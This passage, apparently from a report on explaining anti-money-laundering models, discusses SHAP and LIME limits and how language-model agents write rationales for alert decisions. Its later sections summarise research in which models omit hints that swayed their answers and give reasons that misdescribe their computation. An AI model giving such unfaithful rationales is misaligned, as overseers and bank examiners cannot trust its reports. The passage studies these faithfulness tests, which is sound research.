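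Near-duplicate features can also make the explanation change when a bank retrains its model. If gradient boosting happens to split first on the 7-day ratio, it captures most of the information the two ratios share, and the 30-day version adds little to later trees. Another random seed can reverse their roles. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that in an idealised boosted model the feature chosen first has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about five times as important.

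A short proof shows that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, remain stable under retraining and give every pair a definite order. Equally good models rank two collinear features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings. These results concern a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not its share in one alert, but a bank that lists its model's main drivers for examiners would face the same problem.

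Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 models trained with different seeds and reporting ties between near-duplicates, which cuts reversals to below 1 percent. This would suit a bank's general documentation of its model but is less suitable for the import firm's case file, because only one of those models scored the firm.

### Filling in the missing features

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling-in, which takes unknown values only from customers who match on the known values. Many programs instead use independent filling-in, which takes unknown values from any reference customer.

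Suppose the model uses only the 30-day ratio, which adds 1.8 to the output, and the bank also records a 7-day ratio that always matches it. Independent filling-in credits the 30-day ratio with the full 1.8. Conditional filling-in credits each ratio with 0.9, even though the model never uses the 7-day ratio, because knowing the 7-day ratio reveals the 30-day ratio and so raises the expected output.

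In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues produced the same effect with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP also attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, which the model did not use, because body mass index correlates with features it did use.

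Independent filling-in avoids this error but creates impossible customers. It might combine the import firm's nine deposits of more than $9,000 with another customer's total cash intake of $500. The model's score for this combination enters the average, even though the model could not have been trained on any such case.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concluded that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose and advised against them outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues, who include both creators of SHAP, replied that the right way to fill in missing features depends on the application, with independent filling-in suited to explaining the model and conditional filling-in to explaining relationships in the data.

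They supported this with two experiments. In the first, they ranked loan applicants' features by their shares and then set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling-in than with the one from conditional filling-in. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditional filling-in identified more of the 40 than independent filling-in did.

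The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear, so the independent share of a feature is

φ(i) = β(i) × ( x(i) − μ(i) )

where β is the feature's coefficient, x its value and μ its average. That is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the feature to its average, so independent filling-in was almost bound to win. Such a model also has no interactions in log-odds, and interactions cause the gap between shares and removal effects in the import firm's case.

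Still, Chen and colleagues' distinction is useful to a bank. An explanation of an alert score should be true to the model, which favours independent filling-in. Conditional filling-in could help with a separate check, such as whether the model relies indirectly on the owner's nationality after the bank has excluded it. Either way, the record has to specify the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls an attribution reported without its baseline and its rule for missing features "an underdetermined quantity".

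### Why SHAP and LIME can disagree about one customer

SHAP's shares depend on the baseline, while LIME's coefficients depend on which altered versions of the customer the program creates. Suppose a tree-based model splits customers at more than four near-threshold deposits and again at an account age of six months, and a firm has nine such deposits and a five-month-old account. If LIME changes values only slightly, it will try eight or ten deposits, which does not affect the score, and an account age of seven months, which affects it greatly. LIME then ranks age first and gives the deposits almost nothing. SHAP, which compares the firm with customers who mostly have no such deposits, can rank the deposits above age.

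Both rankings are correct for the comparisons behind them. LIME's shows which small changes would affect the score, while SHAP's shows how the firm differs from the reference customers. An analyst who sees only one chart, with no note of the comparison, cannot tell which of these it shows. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which explanation methods also tended to give widely different results.

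### What a share reveals about small changes

An analyst might want to use a share to predict how the score would change if one feature changed a little, for example if the import firm's account were a month older. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at such questions unless the user knows more about the model.

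Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" differently, for a ranking that orders every pair.) A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

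The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must have room to vary around the customer's value, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the range of change in question. Second, the set of models that the user considers possible must include models that combine any given behaviour near the customer with many different behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

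Two models that use only account age illustrate the proof. Both return 0.6 for the import firm, but around five months the output rises with age in one model and falls in the other. Their outputs for much older accounts can be set so that each model's average over the baseline is 0.23. Account age then gets a share of 0.6 − 0.23 = 0.37 in both models, so no rule based on the share alone can distinguish them. In the worst case, a rule that correctly recognises a rising output 80 percent of the time also mistakes a falling output for a rising one at least 80 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the share and guessing "rising" 80 percent of the time.

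This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets and varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range. They tested whether attributions could predict which way the output would move and whether it would respond unusually strongly. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

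Those experiments did not include boosted trees, which many banks use. Günther and colleagues have a more relevant result, a theorem about decision trees, in the version of their paper dated 30 November 2026. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases. SHAP values computed with independent filling-in are informative when the tree's depth is small, but not when the tree can have any depth. The trees in a boosted model are usually shallow, but writing their sum as a single tree could require a very deep one, so a bank can't assume that the result for shallow trees applies to its model.

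A SHAP share measures a feature's contribution to the score's departure from the baseline, and completeness is an advantage for that purpose. The share was never meant to be a slope, so a positive bar in the chart does not mean that more of the feature would raise the score, although it is commonly read that way.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response to changes in ten features more than 90 percent of the time, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A question about one feature can take far fewer runs. A bank could rescore the import firm at every account age from zero to ten years, in one-month steps, with 121 runs.

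### Features that matter but get no credit

Another criticism applies to exact Shapley values, even for very small models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a feature relevant to a prediction can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature gets a value above zero. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are.

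*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two features, shown here with labels from the import firm's case.

| Near-threshold deposits | New account | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | 1.0 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

The import firm is in the first row. Its deposits guarantee an output of 1.0, and changing the account's age would make no difference. If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Revealing the deposits first raises the average from 0.75 to 1.0, while revealing them after the account age lowers it from 1.25 to 1.0. These steps of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel out, so the deposits get a share of zero. Account age gets 0.25 because revealing it first raises the average. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with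 continuous outputs, so the problem is not limited to small tables.

One objection is that relevance and attribution are different measures. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that researchers have justified Shapley values by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero, and that these examples disprove such claims. Whether they do depends on what "no influence" means. Account age affects this model's output for customers without near-threshold deposits, so giving it credit is consistent with SHAP's rules. But an analyst reading the import firm's chart wants to know which features mattered for this firm, and for that purpose the chart is wrong.

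*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the function v(S), the average output when only some features are known, rather than to Shapley's averaging over feature orders. Létoffé and colleagues describe a corrected v(S) that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives the deposits a score of 1 and account age a score of 0.

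The correction gives each feature in the three-feature model an equal share of one third at an alert cut-off of 60 percent, which is very different from SHAP's result. With any two features known, the average output is below the cut-off, so some values of the third would prevent the alert. Only all three together guarantee it. The equal shares correctly show that the alert depended on every feature, including account age, but they do not show that the deposits moved the score much further.

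Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods' five highest-ranked features on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For boosted trees, agreement averaged between 0.05 and 0.43 on the three datasets, depending partly on whether the ranking took the sign of the SHAP value into account. For a decision tree on a simple dataset of iris flowers, it was 0.84, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" seems too strong. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the corrected method is weakened by guarantees that a single rare combination of values can break. For complicated models, the program checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases.

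Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and its contributions to published discoveries. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. A useful discovery can show that SHAP helped researchers decide where to look, but a bank that puts a SHAP chart in a customer's file needs the chart to be correct for that customer.

### Laundering patterns in a network of transfers

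The import firm might be one of six shops that collect cash and wire it to the same foreign company. The six together would be far more suspicious than any one of them, but the scoring model's features describe only the customer being scored, so no attribution of the firm's score can point to the other five.

Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, argue that SHAP is too coarse to capture the sequence of steps in laundering. They propose explanations that link a flagged transaction to a path of related evidence. A panel of 24 people rated these explanations as more trustworthy and useful than existing ones, but those ratings measure the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

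Graph neural networks can use the wider pattern directly because they treat accounts as points and transfers as links, and each layer passes information one step further along the links. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, trained such models on about 4.5 million synthetic transfers for which the true laundering rings are known. They then used GNNExplainer, a program that searches for the links that matter most to a model's prediction, and compared the links it selected with the other transfers in the ring.

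Overlap was the number of transfers in both the explanation and the ring, divided by the number in either. If each contains five transfers and two are the same, the overlap is two out of eight, or 25 percent. For the best model, GNNExplainer averaged 21.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for random selection and 10.5 percent for the model's own attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each neighbouring account. The table gives the results by pattern. Coverage is the proportion of the ring close enough to the flagged transfer for the model to use.

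| Pattern | Coverage | GNNExplainer overlap | Attention overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.65% | 47.96% | 38.56% |
| Fan-in | 100% | 34.76% | 11.56% |
| Scatter-gather | 100% | 19.69% | 1.15% |
| Cycle | 88% | 18.26% | 1.91% |
| Fan-out | 100% | 16.72% | 5.31% |
| Gather-scatter | 100% | 8.06% | 12.62% |
| Stack | 24.41% | 4.09% | 2.12% |

In a fan-in, many accounts pay into one, as the six shops do. In a stack, money passes through successive layers of accounts. Shahbazi and colleagues attribute the very low overlap for stacks to the model's limited reach. About three quarters of the ring lay too far away for the model to use, so GNNExplainer could not have found that part. They left an eighth pattern, bipartite, out of the table because none of its other transfers were within the model's reach.

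Limited reach probably explains only part of the low overlap. Shahbazi and colleagues compared each explanation only with the reachable part of the ring, so distant transfers should not have lowered the overlap directly. The random pattern had the highest overlap despite only 53.65 percent coverage, while gather-scatter had full coverage and an overlap of 8.06 percent. With only five sampled transactions per pattern, these differences could be partly due to chance.

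Shahbazi and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but it compares the explanation with the laundering ring rather than with what the model used. If the model flagged a transfer because of its amount or payment format, a faithful explanation would not show the ring. A low overlap may mean that GNNExplainer misdescribed the model, or that it correctly described a model that had not used the ring. A counterfactual test could help to distinguish these cases by deleting the transfers that GNNExplainer highlighted, rescoring the flagged transfer, and comparing the change with the effect of deleting the ring's own transfers.

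## How a language-model agent writes the reason for its disposition

After the import firm's alert leaves the scoring model's queue, an agent may review it. A separate program produces a SHAP chart from the scoring model's outputs, but the agent's rationale comes from the same language model that made the decision.

### One review of the import firm

In *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026) built test prompts for anti-money-laundering work from policy text, definitions of laundering patterns, transactions and a required output format. Prompts made from one synthetic dataset averaged about 2,100 tokens (words or word fragments), while the outputs averaged only 72. An agent begins with similar instructions but fetches much of the evidence itself. Its review of the import firm might go as follows.

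1. It requests the last 30 days of transactions and gets the nine deposits and the wire.
2. It requests the customer record and finds the note about market traders who pay in cash.
3. It searches for earlier alerts and finds one that an analyst closed.
4. It searches for documents about the wire and opens the $80,000 invoice.
5. It writes a reasoning trace that weighs this evidence against the instructions.
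6. It fills in a structured disposition, a field that accepts only "close", "keep watching" or "escalate".
7. It writes the rationale for the case file.

The order is less strict in practice because, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, some models also reason between tool calls.

The scoring model processes the same list of features for every customer in one calculation, so a tester can make account age unknown without changing the other features. The agent has no fixed list, and what it finds at one step affects what it looks up next. If a tester hides the note about market traders, the agent might ask for tax records instead, and the rest of its evidence would then change too.

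The software around the agent can also determine the disposition. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyses experiments in which a program extracted each decision from the model's text. If the program found no allowed decision on a compliance alert, it recorded "investigate", and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own choices. No rationale from the model could explain a disposition recorded by default.

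### Three kinds of sentence in a rationale

Suppose the agent closes the alert and writes the five sentences below.

| Sentence in the rationale | Kind |
|---|---|
| The customer made nine cash deposits totaling $85,500 in 12 days. | Fact about the file |
| An $80,000 invoice from the foreign company matches the wire. | Fact about the file |
| Deposits just under $10,000 do not require a SAR on their own. | Policy |
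| Under bank policy, an analyst may close an alert when documents support a lawful purpose. | Policy |
| The alert was closed because the invoice and the firm's cash trade explain the activity. | Cause of the decision |

An analyst can check the facts against the transactions and the invoice, and the policy sentences against the policy text in the agent's instructions. The last sentence of the rationale is harder to check. The analyst can judge from the file whether the invoice and the cash trade explain the activity, but not whether they caused the agent to close the alert, because the file does not record what happened inside the model.

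Khatchadourian proposes measuring a rationale's support as the fraction of its checkable claims that the retained evidence supports. The first four sentences would score four out of four, even if the agent had closed the alert only because an analyst closed the earlier one. The rationale does not mention the earlier alert, and checking each sentence would not expose the omission. The log of tool calls would show that the agent retrieved that alert, but not whether the alert affected its decision.

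### Why a rationale need not report the computation

A language model writes one token at a time. From all the text so far, including what it has already written, it calculates a score z for every possible next token. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose "close" scores 2, "escalate" scores 1 and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the agent closes the alert 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 percent of the time, and at 0 the program always picks the higher-scoring token.

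The model generates the words after "because" by the same procedure, assigning high probabilities to words that would make a fitting reason, given the file and the disposition. It can draw on intermediate results from earlier tokens, so the reason may well be accurate. But no step checks the finished sentence against the computation that produced "close".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described carrying the 1, as children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

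Carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95, so the explanation justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model found it. Similarly, an agent that has learned from analysts' case notes could give an analyst's reason for closing the import firm's alert even if it closed the alert for a different reason.

### Reason first, reason after, or a second model

A bank can choose when the agent writes its rationale. Let x be the instructions and records, d the disposition and r the rationale. If the reason comes first, the program draws

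r from P(r | x), then d from P(d | x, r)

The rationale is then part of the input to the disposition and can influence it. If the reason comes after, the program draws

d from P(d | x), then r from P(r | x, d)

A rationale written after the disposition cannot have influenced it. The rationale can still describe the evidence correctly, and it may also correctly describe what caused the disposition.

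Writing the reason before the decision does not guarantee that the model uses it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two small open models deciding whether to call a tool, much as the agent decides whether to look for an invoice. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity predicted the decision before the models had written any reasoning. It scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

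Esakkiraja and colleagues then altered that activity to push the models towards the opposite decision. This changed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play music. After the intervention, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which some of the reasoning contained invented facts or did not support the answer.

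These results don't show that models always decide before they reason, because a clear-cut decision can be predictable from the file before anyone has made it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, also warn that a classifier may detect only the name a model is about to write. Just before one model named a wrong candidate in a reasoning puzzle, their classifier identified that candidate 97 percent of the time. A classifier trained to find the model's final answer at the same point was right only 22 percent of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and classifier, the final answer was easier to detect than the next name. Their warning applies less to the intervention experiments, which changed decisions as well as predicting them. Still, a bank cannot assume that a rationale determined the disposition just because the model wrote the rationale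 first.

Moving the reason before or after the disposition can also change the disposition. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets, and answering first was mostly better. The order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. Both models are old, but a bank that changes the order should test its agent's decisions again.

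When an agent writes its reason after its disposition, the reason can be unrelated to how it chose the disposition. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) tested small models on a classification rule, a logistic regression whose coefficients were given in the prompt. When the models answered without reasoning first, their answers were no better than guesses, but their explanations worked through the rule and almost always reached the correct class. The explanations therefore could not have been accurate accounts of how the models chose their answers. When the models reasoned first, the errors in their answers and explanations almost always matched.

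The bank could also have a second model write the rationale after the agent has decided. The program then draws

r from Q(r | y, d)

where Q is the second model and y is whatever the bank passes to it. If y is only the case file, the second model is in the position of a new analyst whom a manager asks to defend a colleague's decision. It can produce an accurate and persuasive justification, but it has no access to the agent's computation. If y includes the tool log and the reasoning trace, the second model can also report what the agent retrieved and wrote along the way. But if the agent relied on the earlier alert and left it out of the trace, the second model cannot know that.

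### What OpenAI's notebook verifies

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (July 2026) is a notebook, a document that combines explanations with runnable code. It sets up an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an alert on an invented import company. The company deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash and wires out $28,200 later the same day. By default, the notebook loads a prepared assessment instead of calling the model, so that output is not a sample of the model's writing.

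The agent has three read-only tools: one returns the customer's profile, one lists the transactions, and one runs fixed checks for structuring and rapid movement of money. Its instructions require it to call all three, copy the results of the fixed checks into its findings, identify missing information and leave any filing decision to people. Its output gives the alert one of three postures, none of which closes it: routine review, enhanced review or escalation to a qualified reviewer. The output also contains a summary, two findings, information gaps and next steps.

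Ordinary code then verifies that

- the output refers to the right case;
- the agent called all three tools;
- every transaction it cites exists;
- the transactions and amounts in each finding match a fresh calculation;
- the output neither authorizes the drafting of a SAR nor decides whether to file one.

In one test, OpenAI changes the cash total to $50,000 but keeps the genuine transaction numbers, and the code rejects the assessment. Checking only that the citations exist would miss this error.

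None of these checks examines the posture. The same two findings would pass whether the posture was "routine review" or "escalate", so passing does not show that the findings led to the posture. A record that the agent called a tool also does not show that the result affected its decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes counterfactual tests of the recommendation and a stricter format that lists contradicting or missing evidence separately.

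OpenAI leaves the narrative, the information gaps, the relevance of the evidence and the disposition to a qualified human reviewer. A second agent can draft a SAR narrative only after the reviewer approves the analysis. A rejection stays in the history even if the reviewer approves a later version. The reviewer must also give a reason, but the code checks only that it has at least 12 characters.

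The notebook's visible output follows a reason-after arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model produces fields in the order the format lists them, and the posture comes before the summary and findings. The model does reason before writing the posture, but OpenAI's programming interface does not reveal the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, but the notebook does not. The notebook also turns off storage, and with that setting OpenAI's own interface returns the reasoning only in encrypted form. A bank that copied this design would therefore have no readable reasoning trace in its case file.

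The design would also need new rules to handle the running example. The notebook's fixed checks look for at least three cash deposits just under $10,000 on the same day, but the import firm never makes more than one such deposit a day. The checks would find nothing, but the output format requires two findings, so every assessment of the firm would fail. OpenAI describes the rules as a demonstration and the notebook as a learning aid, not a production system.

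### Why the same alert can get different rationales

An examiner who reruns the scoring model on the import firm gets the same score, 0.6. Rerunning the agent can produce a different rationale because the program draws tokens at random, and one different token changes the input for every token after it. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that answers based on retrieved documents were only 25 to 75 percent consistent at a temperature of 0.2.

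At a temperature of zero, the same tests gave fully consistent results, but not every service is consistent at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Much smaller differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

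An agent can also reach the same disposition from different evidence. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 50 synthetic compliance alerts and 50 data-quality problems. On average, the most common decision for a case accounted for 95 percent of Terra's runs and 94 percent of Sonnet's. The most common sequence of tool calls, including the search terms and results, accounted for only 52 and 45 percent. With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33 percent, when no two runs match.

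Some of these differences are harmless, such as looking up the same records in another order, but others change what the agent could truthfully give as its reason. In one data-quality case, Sonnet called the same tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. Its search in one run found no history, while differently worded searches in the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Sonnet gave a different reason for escalating in each run.

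A few matching runs are weak evidence of stability. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that makes one decision 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time will make the same decision throughout three runs 73 percent of the time, but throughout eight runs only about 43 percent of the time. Even perfect agreement would not show that the rationale is faithful, since an agent can repeat the same wrong reason.

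Rerunning the agent produces a new rationale, which cannot establish why it closed the alert the first time. For an examiner to inspect the original run, the bank has to keep the instructions, each tool call with its search terms and results, the agent's unedited output, and a record of the versions used. Naik and colleagues log the model, prompt, policy and sampling settings when they test a system before release, and a bank could attach the same details to each alert. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol in its July notebook, but by November it recommended GPT-6.2 Astra in its guide for most reasoning work. If the bank had switched models by the time an examiner asked about the import firm, a rerun would show how a different agent handles the alert.

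## Tests of whether a written reason matches the model's behaviour

Finding out whether the invoice led the agent to close the alert on the import firm requires a counterfactual test, because even a complete record of the review can't show this. Researchers have developed four main versions of the test. Their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the versions measure different things.

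### Planted cues

In a planted-cue test, the tester gives a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose explanation credits the hint) / (all switched answers)

In the import firm's case file, the hint could be a note that a senior analyst considers the alert a waste of time. If the agent escalates the alert when the note is absent but closes it when the note is present, a rationale for closing it that cites only the invoice fails the test.

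Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they arranged the answer options in a pattern that hinted at one answer or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues on a range of difficult reasoning tasks without mentioning them in their explanations.

Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with two models trained to produce a reasoning trace. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an analyst cannot infer from a trace's length that it is complete.

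Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of those that contained one. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

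The models acknowledged consistency hints (35.5 percent), which present an answer as the model's own earlier one, and sycophancy hints (53.9 percent), which present it as someone else's opinion, least often. These hints most resemble the contents of a real case file, such as an earlier closure on the same firm or a colleague's view of it. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in a question's metadata and hints that exploit the grading.

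A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of answer texts. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and omit most of the trace. The keyword search may also count traces that mention the hint only to dismiss it. A bank has the same practical problem whichever explanation is right, because a written rationale resembles the answer text and the case file may hold no readable trace.

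Passing a planted-cue test shows that the explanation included one known cause, but doesn't test the rest of the explanation. A failure can also be misleading, because a model that was nearly undecided may switch answers by chance, in which case its explanation correctly omits the cue.

The test also has no cases to examine when models stop following hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Judging by Young's 29 percent, though, hints still had considerable influence on open-weight models in early 2026.

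### Using the explanation to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues base their test on a different principle, that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability.

1. A model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The testers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
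3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will classify the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model classifies the new patient, which settles whether the guesses were right.

If A is the predictor's accuracy, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = ( A(with explanation) − A(without explanation) ) / ( 1 − A(without explanation) )

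Suppose a predictor correctly guesses the agent's disposition on 70 of 100 variations of the import firm's file, and on 79 after reading the rationale. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30 percent. An NSG of 100 percent means perfect prediction after reading the rationale, and a negative NSG means the rationale made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering medical diagnoses, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved the accuracy of the five predictors on average. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

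Some of the remaining errors come from the models' inconsistency rather than their explanations. Qwen3-32B sometimes gives an answer other than its most likely one, so even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer could have reached an NSG of only 77.8 percent. The actual NSG was 35.6 percent, so this randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100 percent. For Gemma-3-27B, it accounts for about a seventh.

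A sensible explanation might help predict a model's behaviour even if a different model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the resulting NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
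| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those written by another model, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models had this advantage too, although they produce no reasoning trace to draw on. But the advantage is small, since 88 to 95 percent of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Most of the information that helped the predictors could therefore have come from any competent model given the case and the answer, including a second model that a bank might use to write its rationales.

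Some explanations are also bad in ways the average doesn't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. The rate of such explanations was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the testers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. An agent could likewise close the import firm's alert on the principle that a matching invoice settles the question, then escalate an otherwise identical file from a firm in another trade.

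In the income task, explanations were misleading more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Examples like this one, which suggest that models hide social bias, were therefore not typical. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble stating their task-related criteria.

A high NSG shows that explanations help predict the model's decisions on nearby cases, but the explanations may still misdescribe how the model computed those decisions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 in an addition when it had actually added in a different way, yet its explanation would have helped a reader predict its other sums.

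### Asking the model what would change its decision

A model can also write its own counterfactual, an edited version of the input meant to reverse its decision. The tester then checks whether the edited input changes the model's decision. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They then had to reverse each judgment by changing as little of the text as possible.

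With x as the original text, x′ as the edited one and f as the model's decision, the score over N texts is

flip rate = (1/N) × (number of texts for which f(x′) ≠ f(x))

The table gives averages over three ways of prompting.

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama | 19.8% | 88.5% |
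| Sentence pairs | Qwen | 51.4% | 93.6% |

The smallest models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the largest 70 to 72 billion. The flip rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in size. Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. For the largest models, only 50 to 59 percent of the edits fell on those words, compared with 26 to 34 percent for the smallest.

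One of the prompts told the model to list the words behind its decision first and then edit only those. This gave the best match with the annotators' evidence in 15 of 20 combinations of task and model, and the smallest edits in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues report that it lowered faithfulness, but their results are more mixed. The flip rate averaged 63 percent over the 20 combinations, against 62 percent for the plain prompt and 65 percent when the model's earlier decision was left in the conversation. The drop is clear only for some models, such as the largest Qwen model on film reviews, whose rate fell from 94 to 83 percent. Still, a bank that tells its agent to identify the key evidence first may get rationales that look more like an analyst's but are no more faithful.

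A successful edit proves only that the change was enough to reverse the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a model rewrites a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging so that it calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The judgment will almost certainly change, but the edit does not show which of the three complaints mattered. An agent could just as easily reverse its closure of the import firm's alert by adding a confession from the owner to the file. An edit that only removes the invoice is more informative, because it tests something that was in the file when the agent decided.

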